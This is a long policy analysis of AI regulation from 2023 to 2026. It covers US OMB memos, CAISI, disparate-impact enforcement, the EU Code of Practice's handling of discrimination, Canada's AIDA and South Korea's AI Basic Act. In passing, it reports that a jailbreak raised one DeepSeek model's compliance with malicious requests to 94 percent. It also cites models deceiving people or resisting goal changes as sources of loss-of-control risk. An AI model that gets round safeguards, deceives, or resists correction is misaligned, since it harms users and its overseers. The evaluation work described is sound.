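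M-25-21 still presumes that 15 groups of uses are high-impact. They include facial recognition and crime forecasting by police, risk assessments of asylum seekers, federal hiring and the detection of benefit fraud. The memo no longer lists child custody recommendations or tenant screening separately, although such tools may still meet its general definition of high-impact.

A change in wording narrows the list further. M-24-10 covered listed tools that would "significantly influence" a decision, while M-25-21 covers only those that serve as a principal basis for one. An agency could argue that a fraud detector doesn't meet this test because it only helps investigators decide where to look. Agencies still have to publish summaries when they decide that a listed use isn't high-impact, but they now send the full decision to OMB only on request.

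The fraud detector described earlier wrongly flags 2 percent of honest claimants in one ethnic group and 6 percent in another. If the tool counts as high-impact, the agency still has to test it, assess its effects on civil rights and get an independent review of the assessment. But none of the seven minimum practices explicitly requires the agency to compare error rates by group. If the agency finds the gap anyway, it has to plan for harms such as "unlawful discrimination", but its lawyers may conclude that an unintended gap is lawful.

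The memorandum exempts pilot projects of limited scale and duration if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them. Chief AI Officers can still grant waivers, and the exemptions for national security systems and intelligence agencies remain.

Brookings emphasised the continuity between the two administrations' memoranda. The Federation of American Scientists also found similarities but described M-25-21 as more flexible and more dependent on agencies. Both descriptions fit the text. An agency that took M-24-10 seriously could keep most of its procedures under M-25-21, but the new memorandum also gave reluctant agencies several ways to do less.

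Agencies had 365 days to document that they followed the minimum practices or stop using the AI. The new deadline, 3 April 2026, was 16 months after M-24-10's original one. It is unclear how many agencies met it. OMB told agencies to be ready to report their compliance but did not require each of them to publish proof. The waiver summaries are only a partial guide, because they cover the practices an agency formally waived but not those it failed to follow without a waiver.

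### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The new administration could easily have closed the AI Safety Institute, which had no basis in statute. Instead, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

The change of direction had begun by March, when *Wired* reported that NIST had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from its instructions to researchers who worked with the institute, and had asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". NIST had therefore dropped the vocabulary of both the civil-rights and frontier-risk agendas, even though the institute's published model tests had not covered discrimination.

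CAISI kept much of the institute's technical work. Lutnick told it to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and to test models for national security risks, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. He added the tasks of evaluating foreign AI systems and defending US companies against burdensome regulation abroad. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When CAISI used a common method of getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US reference models.

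The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Executive Order 14179 had required, explicitly separated the civil-rights and frontier-risk agendas. Officials kept part of the frontier-risk agenda, giving CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. They rejected much of the civil-rights agenda's language and told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework.

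Compulsory reporting did not return with the new centre. The Defense Production Act still gave the president power to collect information from industry, so Trump could have reissued the reporting duty without the civil-rights provisions. He did not sign an order on frontier models until June 2026, 17 months after the revocation. Developers continued to share some information with governments voluntarily. TIME had predicted that ending the reporting duty might have little immediate effect, because most leading developers had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to share safety information with governments.

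### "Woke AI" and discrimination without intent

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under its two principles, large language models that agencies buy should be truthful and neutral, without "ideological dogmas such as DEI" in their answers unless a user asks for them. One of Trump's examples was a model that had changed the race or sex of popes and other historical figures in the images it produced.

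OMB issued guidance on the order in December 2025. Agencies must write the principles into contracts for language models, and a supplier that violates them may have to pay for removing its model. Suppliers can show neutrality by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions they give a model, without handing over its weights. Trump kept the Biden administration's practice of influencing AI companies through government contracts, but applied it to a different kind of bias than M-24-18, which had used contracts to obtain tests for discrimination.

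A change in civil-rights enforcement outside AI policy probably matters more to people rejected by software. Under the disparate-impact doctrine, a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it harms one group much more than another without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The hiring software in the opening example, which passed 50 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants, is a typical case. Its buyer may not have meant to exclude anyone, so intent would be hard to prove.

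On 23 April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination complaints, then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact cases by the end of September. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into employment law in 1991, so a rejected applicant can still sue an employer, but usually without federal help.

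This retreat also affects M-25-21, which OMB published 20 days before the April order. The memorandum requires agencies to plan for "unlawful discrimination" but does not define the phrase, so if officials treat fewer unequal results as unlawful, it requires them to correct fewer.

### Biden measures that leaned to one agenda

If combining the agendas doomed the order, measures that dealt mainly with one of them should have fared differently.

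| Measure | Main subject | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, October 2022 | Civil rights | It had no legal force, so Trump had nothing to revoke; it left the White House website with the change of administration |
| Executive Order 14091, February 2023 | Racial equity, including discrimination by algorithms | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| National security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | Security agencies and frontier models | Trump put it under review on 20 January 2025 |
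| AI chip diffusion rule, January 2025 | Exports of advanced chips and model weights | Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule |
| AI infrastructure order, January 2025 | Data centres on federal land | Trump replaced it on 23 July 2025 |

Trump also revoked civil-rights measures that had been issued separately from the AI order. The same list of revocations included Executive Order 14091, which had told agencies to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination, and Biden's 2022 order on policing, which had called for a study of facial recognition and predictive algorithms. Trump would very probably have revoked a separate order on AI and civil rights the same day.

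Measures that dealt mainly with security or infrastructure survived the first day, but some did not last much longer. The diffusion rule limited exports of advanced chips to most countries, and exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It contained no civil-rights provisions. As a published regulation, it should have been harder to remove than an executive order. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, campaigned against it. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, Commerce announced that it would not enforce it. Officials said the rule would have burdened companies and offended friendly countries.

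The infrastructure order is a weaker comparison because it gave companies something they wanted. It offered federal sites for data centres and the power plants to run them, on conditions that included clean energy. According to Counsel Stack, Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14318. The new order also aimed to speed up data centre construction, but under different conditions.

The October 2024 memorandum complicates the comparison because it contained elements of both agendas. It made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with companies for testing frontier models, and a companion framework prohibited some uses of AI on civil-liberties grounds, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights. In Executive Order 14148, Trump gave his National Security Advisor 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which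 to rescind. The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), his second list of revocations, from March, did not include the AI memorandum.

### Why the order fell

Research on executive orders suggests that Biden's order was unlikely to last, whatever it contained. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), the political scientist Sharece Thrower found that the survival of orders issued between 1937 and 2013 depended on political conditions at signing, later political conditions, and features of the orders themselves. Biden's successor was from the other party and had campaigned against the order, and Congress had passed no law to support its reporting duty.

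Presidents don't reverse everything their rivals do. Biden revoked six of Trump's orders on regulation on his first day in 2021 but left Trump's 2019 and 2020 AI orders in place. OMB used the 2020 order, which sets principles for agencies' use of AI, as a basis for its memo M-25-21. Partisan reversal therefore makes the January 2025 revocation unsurprising but doesn't fully explain it.

In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer called the platform's promise a backlash against making AI law "by executive decree". In a statement quoted by Defense One, he also said that Biden's order had spoiled bipartisan progress in Congress. Republican support for the AI Safety Institute bill nine months after the order suggests that some of that cooperation had survived.

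Some Republicans and technology companies objected specifically to the order's use of the Defense Production Act. This objection applies only to the reporting duty, which Trump could have deleted while keeping the rest of the order. Trump invoked the Act himself in March 2025 to increase mineral production, so he did not object to broad uses of it in general.

Industry opposition better explains what happened to the frontier-risk rules. In December 2023 the investor Ben Horowitz had criticised attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D" and promised that his firm would support candidates who shared its views. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order burdened small businesses, although Commerce expected its reporting rule to cover no more than 15 companies. But OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill to make the AI Safety Institute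 permanent. Many companies disliked compulsory rules but accepted voluntary testing, which is roughly what survived.

Trump's own explanations varied. He talked about censorship in 2023, and about diversity, borders and climate on the day of the revocation. In December 2025, he described Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order published in the Federal Register.

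Combining the agendas probably did some harm to the frontier-risk rules. It let opponents describe the whole order as left-wing, and the reporting duty ended on Trump's first day while the national security memorandum got a review. But a separate reporting order might not have lasted much longer. Cruz opposed compulsory reporting as well as bias rules, Trump could have restored the duty without the civil-rights provisions but did not, and Commerce abandoned the diffusion rule within four months.

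There is little sign that combining civil-rights protections with frontier-risk rules either hurt the protections or helped them survive. Trump revoked separate equity orders on the same day, and his retreat from disparate impact covered employers and landlords whether or not they used AI. Safety researchers and national security specialists supported other parts of the order, but their support did not prevent any of this. What remained of M-24-10 survived more because a 2020 law required OMB to issue guidance than because of the combination.

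## Drafting the EU Code of Practice, September 2024 to July 2025

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but legislators left most of the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. The drafters also had to decide whether developers must check their models for discrimination as well as for dangers such as help with biological weapons, because the Act's definition of systemic risk left this unclear.

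### Who wrote the Code

The Commission's AI Office held the opening meeting online on 30 September 2024. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, there were nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics. They joined four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance, but only for models that pose systemic risk.

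Participants could comment, but 13 chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, and gave them legal advice. Nine of them ran the three groups on systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, who also led the international review of AI risks that Senator Cruz cited, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Matthias Samwald, an Austrian professor who works on testing AI models, chaired the group on risk assessment. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow with long experience in technology policy, chaired the group on governance.

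*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes the vice-chairs, who included a co-founder of the UK's AI Safety Institute, another of its early members, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Cruz had attacked as a left-wing group. Most of the nine had worked on testing or governing advanced AI. This experience was relevant, but it may have made it easier for them to write about weapons and loss of control than about discrimination.

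Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024, because the Commission said the Code was mainly addressed to them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained that these meetings gave industry privileged access, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre think tank. The chairs later planned extra workshops for civil society groups and for companies that build on other firms' models, when the last round of drafting was starting (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025).

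The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models took effect.

### Discrimination in the first two drafts

The first draft, which the European Commission published on 14 November 2024, lists six risks that companies "will treat" as systemic. They are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the use of models to automate AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The draft defines the last as "Large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". Companies "may" identify further risks, such as large-scale invasions of privacy.

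Civil-rights advocates were unhappy with this list even though it included discrimination. CDT Europe, the Brussels branch of the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, complained that discrimination came last, behind risks the group considered speculative. It wanted the drafters to remove the words "large-scale" and "illegal", because harm to a small minority might not count as large-scale and the law on discrimination by AI was unsettled. It also worried that companies would spend limited resources on the risks of weapons and loss of control rather than on harms that researchers had already documented.

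CDT Europe's comments show that some advocates saw civil-rights protections and frontier-risk rules as competing for developers' attention. CDT Europe was judging the models of 2024, and models have since become much better at hacking.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, made a related criticism in *EU AI Act* (2024). It argued that the list followed the priorities of a few large developers and neglected accidents caused by careless use of AI on a huge scale, such as faulty AI-written code causing a worldwide computer outage. It also thought small companies would struggle to assess the risks those developers prioritized, because there was little shared evidence or agreed method.

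The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published five weeks after the first, shortens the compulsory list by moving automated research into a broader risk called "loss of human oversight". Discrimination stays on the list. Companies "commit to treating" as systemic any "Risks from model propensities causing large-scale illegal discrimination", where a propensity is a tendency rather than an ability. In the draft's example, companies build many products on one model and pass its illegal discriminatory patterns on to all of them.

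The second draft, from December, required companies to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, from the Italian legal website Filodiritto, also says that companies "must treat" it as one. Torchio and Goodger write, incorrectly, that discrimination became optional in that draft. The mistake may come from the draft's separate list of additional risks, which companies only had to consider when they looked for further systemic risks. That list covers privacy, other fundamental rights, and harm from model malfunction or bias.

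### The change of March 2025

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (11 March 2025) no longer requires companies to assess the risk of discrimination. It requires them to assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It moves discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression to a list of "Other types of risks for potential consideration".

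| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
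| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | For potential consideration | Companies consider fundamental rights, then decide whether a risk is systemic |
| Privacy | Companies may add it | Companies must consider it | For potential consideration | Same as for discrimination |

Critics called the second list optional, and it nearly was. A company had to assess a systemic risk outside the first list only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose that risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The drafters described the second list as risks that companies "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

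The change also meant that a company had to define levels of risk, including one it would not accept, only for the four compulsory risks. Outside assessors would examine only the risks the company had selected, so they had no duty to object if it had left out discrimination.

The third draft kept some references to rights. It counted exploiting people because of protected characteristics, such as race, as harmful manipulation, and it listed "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of systemic risk. A company might therefore study bias while assessing another risk, but it no longer had to treat unfair decisions as a risk in themselves.

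The drafters explained that they had limited the compulsory list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They thought some of the risks they had dropped were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws dealt with them better.

### Whether systemic risk has to come from advanced capabilities

The drafters base their legal argument on Article 3(65), which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Their narrow reading excludes ordinary bias, however harmful, because weaker models share it, but includes substantial help with designing a pathogen if only the most advanced models can give it.

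CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that companies should also consider the scale of a model's effects, even if its bias is no worse than a small model's. CDT relies on Recital 110 of the AI Act and on the duty to report serious incidents, both of which cover fundamental rights. It adds that the Act lets the Commission write its own specifications if technical standards don't adequately address those rights, and finds it odd that a code could neglect them.

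The legislators who had negotiated the Act also objected. In March 2025 the Parliament's lead negotiators and representatives of the Spanish presidency wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) summarises their argument that wide adoption of a model can create a systemic risk even if advanced capabilities do not. The paper, whose co-author Caroli had worked on the Act for Brando Benifei, also says that legislators deliberately borrowed the wording of Recital 110 from the G7 code of conduct.

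The negotiators' letter, written a year after they finished the Act, is good evidence that they wanted model developers to deal with discrimination, but it can't change the Act's text. The wording of the definition gives them less support. Wide reach can make a risk's impact significant, but it does not satisfy the separate requirement about capabilities.

Still, the narrow reading doesn't explain why the drafters treated discrimination differently in March than in December. The second draft listed discrimination even though its criteria for choosing risks already included "Specific to high-impact capabilities". Classing bias as a tendency rather than a capability doesn't explain the change either, because loss of control also depends partly on tendencies, such as deceiving people or resisting changes to a model's goals, and it remained compulsory.

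### Whether bias belongs to the model or its use

CDT's joint letter *Civil society’s urgent warning* also answers the argument that risks to rights arise more clearly when someone uses a model. It says that these risks can arise in the model too, and that the Act expects developers to deal with systemic risks whether or not other companies also have duties.

Each side is partly right, as the hiring tool described earlier shows. Suppose the model's developer gives it 1,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The model gives the applicant with the foreign-sounding name a lower score in 300 pairs, a higher score in 100, and the same score in the rest. The developer then has evidence of bias before anyone has built a hiring tool with the model.

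But the developer can't tell from this test how many applicants will miss out on a job because of the difference. A supermarket that interviews everyone above a low score may reject few people because of it, while one that interviews only the top 5 percent may reject many. Some of the harm therefore depends on the employer's decisions. Hugging Face, which disliked the list's emphasis on frontier risks, also questioned how well anyone could measure large-scale discrimination outside a particular use.

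Hugging Face thought the same problem was even worse for manipulation. A persuasive message may do little harm or a great deal, depending on who sends it, to whom and why. The drafters nevertheless kept manipulation on the compulsory list, so the fact that discrimination depends on use can't by itself explain why they removed it. (They had also recognised in December that developers might be able to assess some risks without being able to reduce them.)

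Some evidence suggests that bias can grow with a model's abilities. CDT cites research on African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, which found that larger models could understand the dialect better but be more prejudiced against its speakers. This comes closer to meeting the Act's capability test than most evidence on bias, because a model has to recognise a dialect before it can treat its speakers differently. However, the research covers only one American dialect, and smaller models may also be prejudiced.

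Developers are also often the only people who can inspect the training data. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a dataset in which outside researchers found child sexual abuse material. The researchers could inspect it only because it was open, and most developers do not publish their training data. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that signed the joint letter, compared general-purpose models to car engines, which governments regulate for safety without separately certifying every vehicle that uses them. The comparison works well for bias that comes from training data, because customers cannot remove that bias from the model. It works less well for a supermarket's choice of cut-off, which the supermarket controls as a driver controls a car.

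### Whether other laws already covered discrimination

The drafters named the AI Act's rules for AI systems and EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. CDT reviewed each of these laws and found gaps in all of them.

The Act's high-risk rules would cover the hiring tool, but not every use of a biased model. Software that helps private landlords choose tenants, for example, may fall outside the high-risk list. CDT argues that even where the rules apply, the company that builds the tool only has to manage risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design, so bias inherited from the model might go unaddressed.

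CDT probably overstates this gap. The software company could remove names from applications before giving them to the model, or choose another model, but only if it first discovered the bias. The third draft required developers to document how they had checked their training data for bias, but not to give customers that information by default. Developers only had to provide any other information customers needed to understand the model, and CDT doubted that developers would volunteer much.

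The other laws are weaker substitutes. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments that cover fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to a few very large technology companies and requires no such assessment. Data protection law can apply to models trained on personal data, but regulators decide case by case whether a model still contains personal data.

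Existing discrimination law covers the supermarket regardless of the Code, but a rejected applicant can use it only after the harm and may not know that a model was involved. The drafters' reliance on the high-risk rules also looks less safe in hindsight, because legislators later postponed those rules.

### Why the drafters changed course

Neither the Act nor the team of chairs and vice-chairs changed between December and March. The drafters may have considered the law more carefully. They had warned in December that they had left some parts of the text unchanged only because they had not had time to consider them. They then received 336 submissions on the second draft, and may have found the legal objections persuasive.

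Another explanation is that they wanted more companies to sign. Companies can refuse a voluntary code, so their objections carry more weight than they would against a law. Torchio and Goodger report that industry, particularly foreign companies, opposed strict measures on risk and copyright and repeatedly threatened not to sign. The joint letter quotes the chairs as saying they wanted to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by using a safety framework that many companies already had. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues add that a participant at a 24 March workshop spoke of reducing requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovations.

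The companies' case has some merit. A very broad definition of systemic risk would force developers to spend time and money assessing models that pose little danger. Developers are also more likely to follow the Code properly if they can use methods they already know. But the joint letter pointed out that all but one of the company frameworks the chairs had cited failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. A code built on those frameworks would tend to leave out the same subjects.

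There is little sign that the drafters gave up protections against discrimination in return for stricter frontier rules. The third draft strengthened the requirement for outside assessment of models, but it also dropped a fixed re-evaluation every six months and required companies to publish safety documents only where this was necessary to assess or reduce risks. Changes that loosened parts of both agendas look more like a general effort to simplify the Code than a trade between them. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) criticised the weaker transparency rules and two of the risk categories that the drafters had kept.

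The dispute also led Pour Demain and The Future Society, which work on risks from advanced AI, to sign the joint letter alongside children's-rights and free-expression groups. Their support fits the argument that combining civil-rights protections with frontier-risk rules can win allies for both, although they had no vote on the text.

### The final text

The July 2025 Code has three chapters. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models pose systemic risk.

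The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, keeps the four compulsory risks from March and calls them "specified systemic risks". It also changes how companies look for others. A company has to:

1. List risks that the model could pose and that could be systemic, starting from a set of broad types. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives these as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society.
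2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk on its list.
3. Decide which of them are systemic.
4. Add the four specified risks, whatever it decided about the rest.

For each risk it identifies, the company then describes how the harm could happen, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has to add safeguards and assess the risk again. It must complete this process before it puts the model on the EU market.

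Fundamental rights are therefore part of the search for systemic risks from the beginning, which is an improvement on the third draft. The developer of the model in the hiring example has to consider whether bias could be a systemic risk. But it can still use the argument about high-impact capabilities to conclude that bias isn't one, because the chapter directs companies to resolve doubts about the list by going back to the definition in Article 3(65).

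The AI Office has some influence over that decision. When signatories compile their lists, they must consider relevant information from the office and its panel of independent scientists. If the office published evidence that a model's bias was spreading through hiring tools, signatories would have to take it into account.

Torchio and Goodger praised the final text for no longer ranking systemic risks. Their praise is too generous, because companies must assess four risks in every case but can exclude others when identifying risks. In the same brief, they ask the AI Office to add discrimination to the appendix in a future revision.

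Torchio and Goodger were more critical of what the drafters removed late in the process, including protection for whistleblowers and companies' assessments of whether their own safety frameworks were adequate. The published chapter partly contradicts them. Companies still have to assess their frameworks at least once a year, and the text refers to EU whistleblower law, though the third draft had made protection from retaliation a separate commitment. Torchio and Goodger also report that experts in the working groups complained of a lack of transparency from around the time of the third draft. Overall, the two judged the Code an acceptable compromise.

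People concerned with frontier risk had more reason to be pleased. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, predicted that the Code would probably make leading companies' practices safer. The four frontier-related risks had remained in every draft, and developers had to assess them without first showing that the risks met the legal definition.

### Who signed

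The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had lobbied for lighter rules in 2023, also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it follows the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

Meta refused to sign. It still has to obey the Act, but it can't cite the Code as evidence that it does. No major Chinese developer has signed either.

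xAI's choice suggests that the frontier-risk provisions were not the main obstacle for every company. It accepted the chapter with the most demanding safety duties and rejected the two that apply to all developers. It also accepted the duty to consider fundamental rights, which is in the safety chapter, so its decision says little about how companies felt about civil rights.

Signing had practical advantages. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance, and the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. According to Torchio and Goodger, the AI Office also planned to be more lenient with signatories during the first year. It could not fine anyone under the rules for general-purpose AI models until August 2026 in any case.

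### Whether companies assess risks to rights

The company frameworks published before the Code suggest that many developers would not assess discrimination unless they had to. According to the joint letter, Meta and Google left bias and discrimination out of their frontier safety frameworks. They may have tested for bias under other policies, but a test outside the framework would not necessarily lead to a decision about whether the model was safe enough to release.

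METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, later published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) to show what a developer's framework might look like. The template draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter but focuses on potential catastrophic risks. METR wrote it for an imaginary company, so it is evidence of how specialists interpret the Code, not of what any signatory does.

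Better evidence should come from the reports that signatories must give the AI Office for each model. Companies must document how they searched for systemic risks and, according to Torchio and Goodger, publish summaries of their findings. A company that covers the four specified risks and dismisses discrimination in a sentence would meet the Code's formal requirement to consider fundamental rights, but the AI Office could ask it to justify its decision.

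## Combined laws in Canada, South Korea and Brazil, 2022 to 2026

Canada, South Korea and Brazil drafted AI laws that resemble the EU's, with rules for sensitive uses such as hiring and further duties for general-purpose or very large models. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026. Brazil's bill passed the Senate in December 2024 and then stalled in the lower house. Canada's bill also covered privacy, South Korea's law covers industrial policy, and Brazil's bill covers copyright.

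### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as one part of Bill C-27. The other two parts would have rewritten the privacy law for businesses and created a privacy tribunal.

AIDA regulated "high-impact" systems but left ministers to define that term later. In a debate published on openparliament.ca, one MP repeated a colleague's complaint that C-27 was "three bills in one" and asked when anyone would know what it meant.

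The law firm BLG (2022) explained that AIDA aimed to prevent harm to individuals and "biased output". Harm included injury, psychological harm, property damage and economic loss. Biased output meant unjustified differences in treatment on grounds that Canadian human-rights law already protects, such as race or sex. AIDA gave individuals no new rights.

On 28 November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a parliamentary committee extensive amendments, which his department published with an explanation (ISED (2023)). They defined a high-impact system as one intended for use in any of seven areas:

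- employment decisions
- decisions about whether to serve someone, at what price and how soon
- identifying people from biometric data or assessing their behaviour or state of mind
- moderating and ranking online content
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and tribunals
- policing

AIDA would not have bound government bodies themselves, but companies that sold tools to the police or courts would have had to comply.

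The amendments also set out duties for general-purpose systems. Before releasing one, a company would have had to assess the effects of any reasonably foreseeable use, reduce the risks of harm and biased output, test whether its safeguards worked, and get a qualified third party to check its compliance. Whoever ran the system would have had to keep monitoring it. If they found it had caused serious harm, they would have had to report to a new AI and Data Commissioner and shut the system down until they had better safeguards. The minister could also have ordered a company to withdraw a system that posed a risk of imminent and serious harm, a power that Biden's order did not give to anyone.

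The drafters of the EU Code of Practice argued over whether a model's developer should have to look for bias. Canada's amendments would have required developers to do so, because the duties to assess and reduce a general-purpose system's risks covered biased output as well as harm. Anyone who supplied a model for use in a hiring tool would have had to take steps against bias in the model, and the tool's maker would have had to make sure the supplier had done so. This would have closed much of the gap that CDT found in the EU rules.

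The frontier-risk rules were less developed. The amendments set no training-compute threshold, so the same basic duties would have applied to a modest chatbot and the most capable model. ISED's explanation focused on disinformation and realistic synthetic media rather than weapons or loss of control. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would still have raised a risk of physical harm, but regulations would have had to specify how to test for that risk.

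### Why the Canadian bill failed

Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament prorogued. This ended every unfinished government bill, including C-27, which was still in committee after two and a half years.

AIDA died when the parliamentary session ended, but that does not explain why the bill had taken so long. MPs approved the bill in principle at second reading on 24 April 2023, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*. They voted on the AI part separately and it passed, so AIDA had majority support at that stage without relying on the privacy provisions.

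Putting the AI rules in the same bill as the privacy law did slow them down later. When the committee asked for the text of the government's amendments in October 2023, it wanted the privacy amendments first and agreed to wait for the AI amendments until its hearings on AI. A separate AI bill would not have had to wait for the privacy law, though it might still have had to wait for committee time.

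Poor preparation probably did more damage to AIDA. The government had done little public consultation before introducing the bill. Champagne acknowledged in his letter that the most consistent request since then had been for more clarity. His amendments, proposed 17 months after he introduced the bill, would have replaced most of its central duties. Critics had also objected that the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would enforce the law. The amendments would have moved investigations to the Commissioner, who would still have worked inside the minister's department.

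The government introduced an earlier privacy bill, C-11, in 2020 without an AI part. It also died in Parliament, when Trudeau called an election in 2021. Canadian governments can lose a bill this way whatever it contains, particularly when they lack a majority and can't control the timetable.

Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, could have reintroduced AIDA, but his government's AI strategy of June 2026 instead emphasised jobs, Canadian control of technology and wider use of AI. In *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, Ha (2026) found little in it on safety. The government did return to privacy legislation, with a bill that would recognise privacy as a fundamental right, described in The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026). Karadeglija's survey of that month's measures, *Here's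 what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026), also lists a social media ban for children under 16, but no successor to AIDA. In September the AI minister, Evan Solomon, confirmed plans for a technology regulator "with teeth", as Nichols (2026) reported in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator*.

AIDA lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. Weak drafting and its bundling with privacy legislation had made it vulnerable, and the government did not reintroduce it because its priorities had changed. The combination of civil-rights and frontier-risk provisions seems to have mattered little, since the duties for general-purpose systems were proposed late and never reached a vote.

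### South Korea's AI Basic Act

In South Korea, an AI bill introduced in 2021 also lapsed when the legislative term ended after the elections of April 2024. By November 2024 members of the new National Assembly had proposed about 20 AI bills, which a subcommittee merged into one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*.

The Assembly passed the merged bill on 26 December 2024, three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol briefly declared martial law. Much of the Act promotes the AI industry, with provisions for data centres, training data and help for start-ups. These provisions gave members who had little interest in either kind of regulation a reason to vote for it.

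South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET translation, 2025) lists the areas in which AI can be "high-impact". They include energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, health care, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, school assessment, government decisions about public services, and judgements that significantly affect a person's rights, such as those on jobs and loans. The list covers both physical safety and civil rights, as the US memorandum M-24-10 does.

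A company that offers high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, explain results as far as is technically possible, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records. It should "endeavour" to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but it doesn't have to. The Act encourages these assessments by directing government bodies to favour products that have had one. Unlike the EU AI Act, the Act doesn't ban any uses of AI.

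Article 32, the frontier-risk provision, requires developers of AI systems above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government set the threshold by decree at 10^26 operations, as the law firm Cooley explained in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). That matches Biden's general threshold, so the model in the earlier hiring example would be exempt here too.

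Digital Today reported that a system has to meet every criterion in the decree, of which compute is one. In the EU, by contrast, compute alone triggers the presumption of systemic risk.

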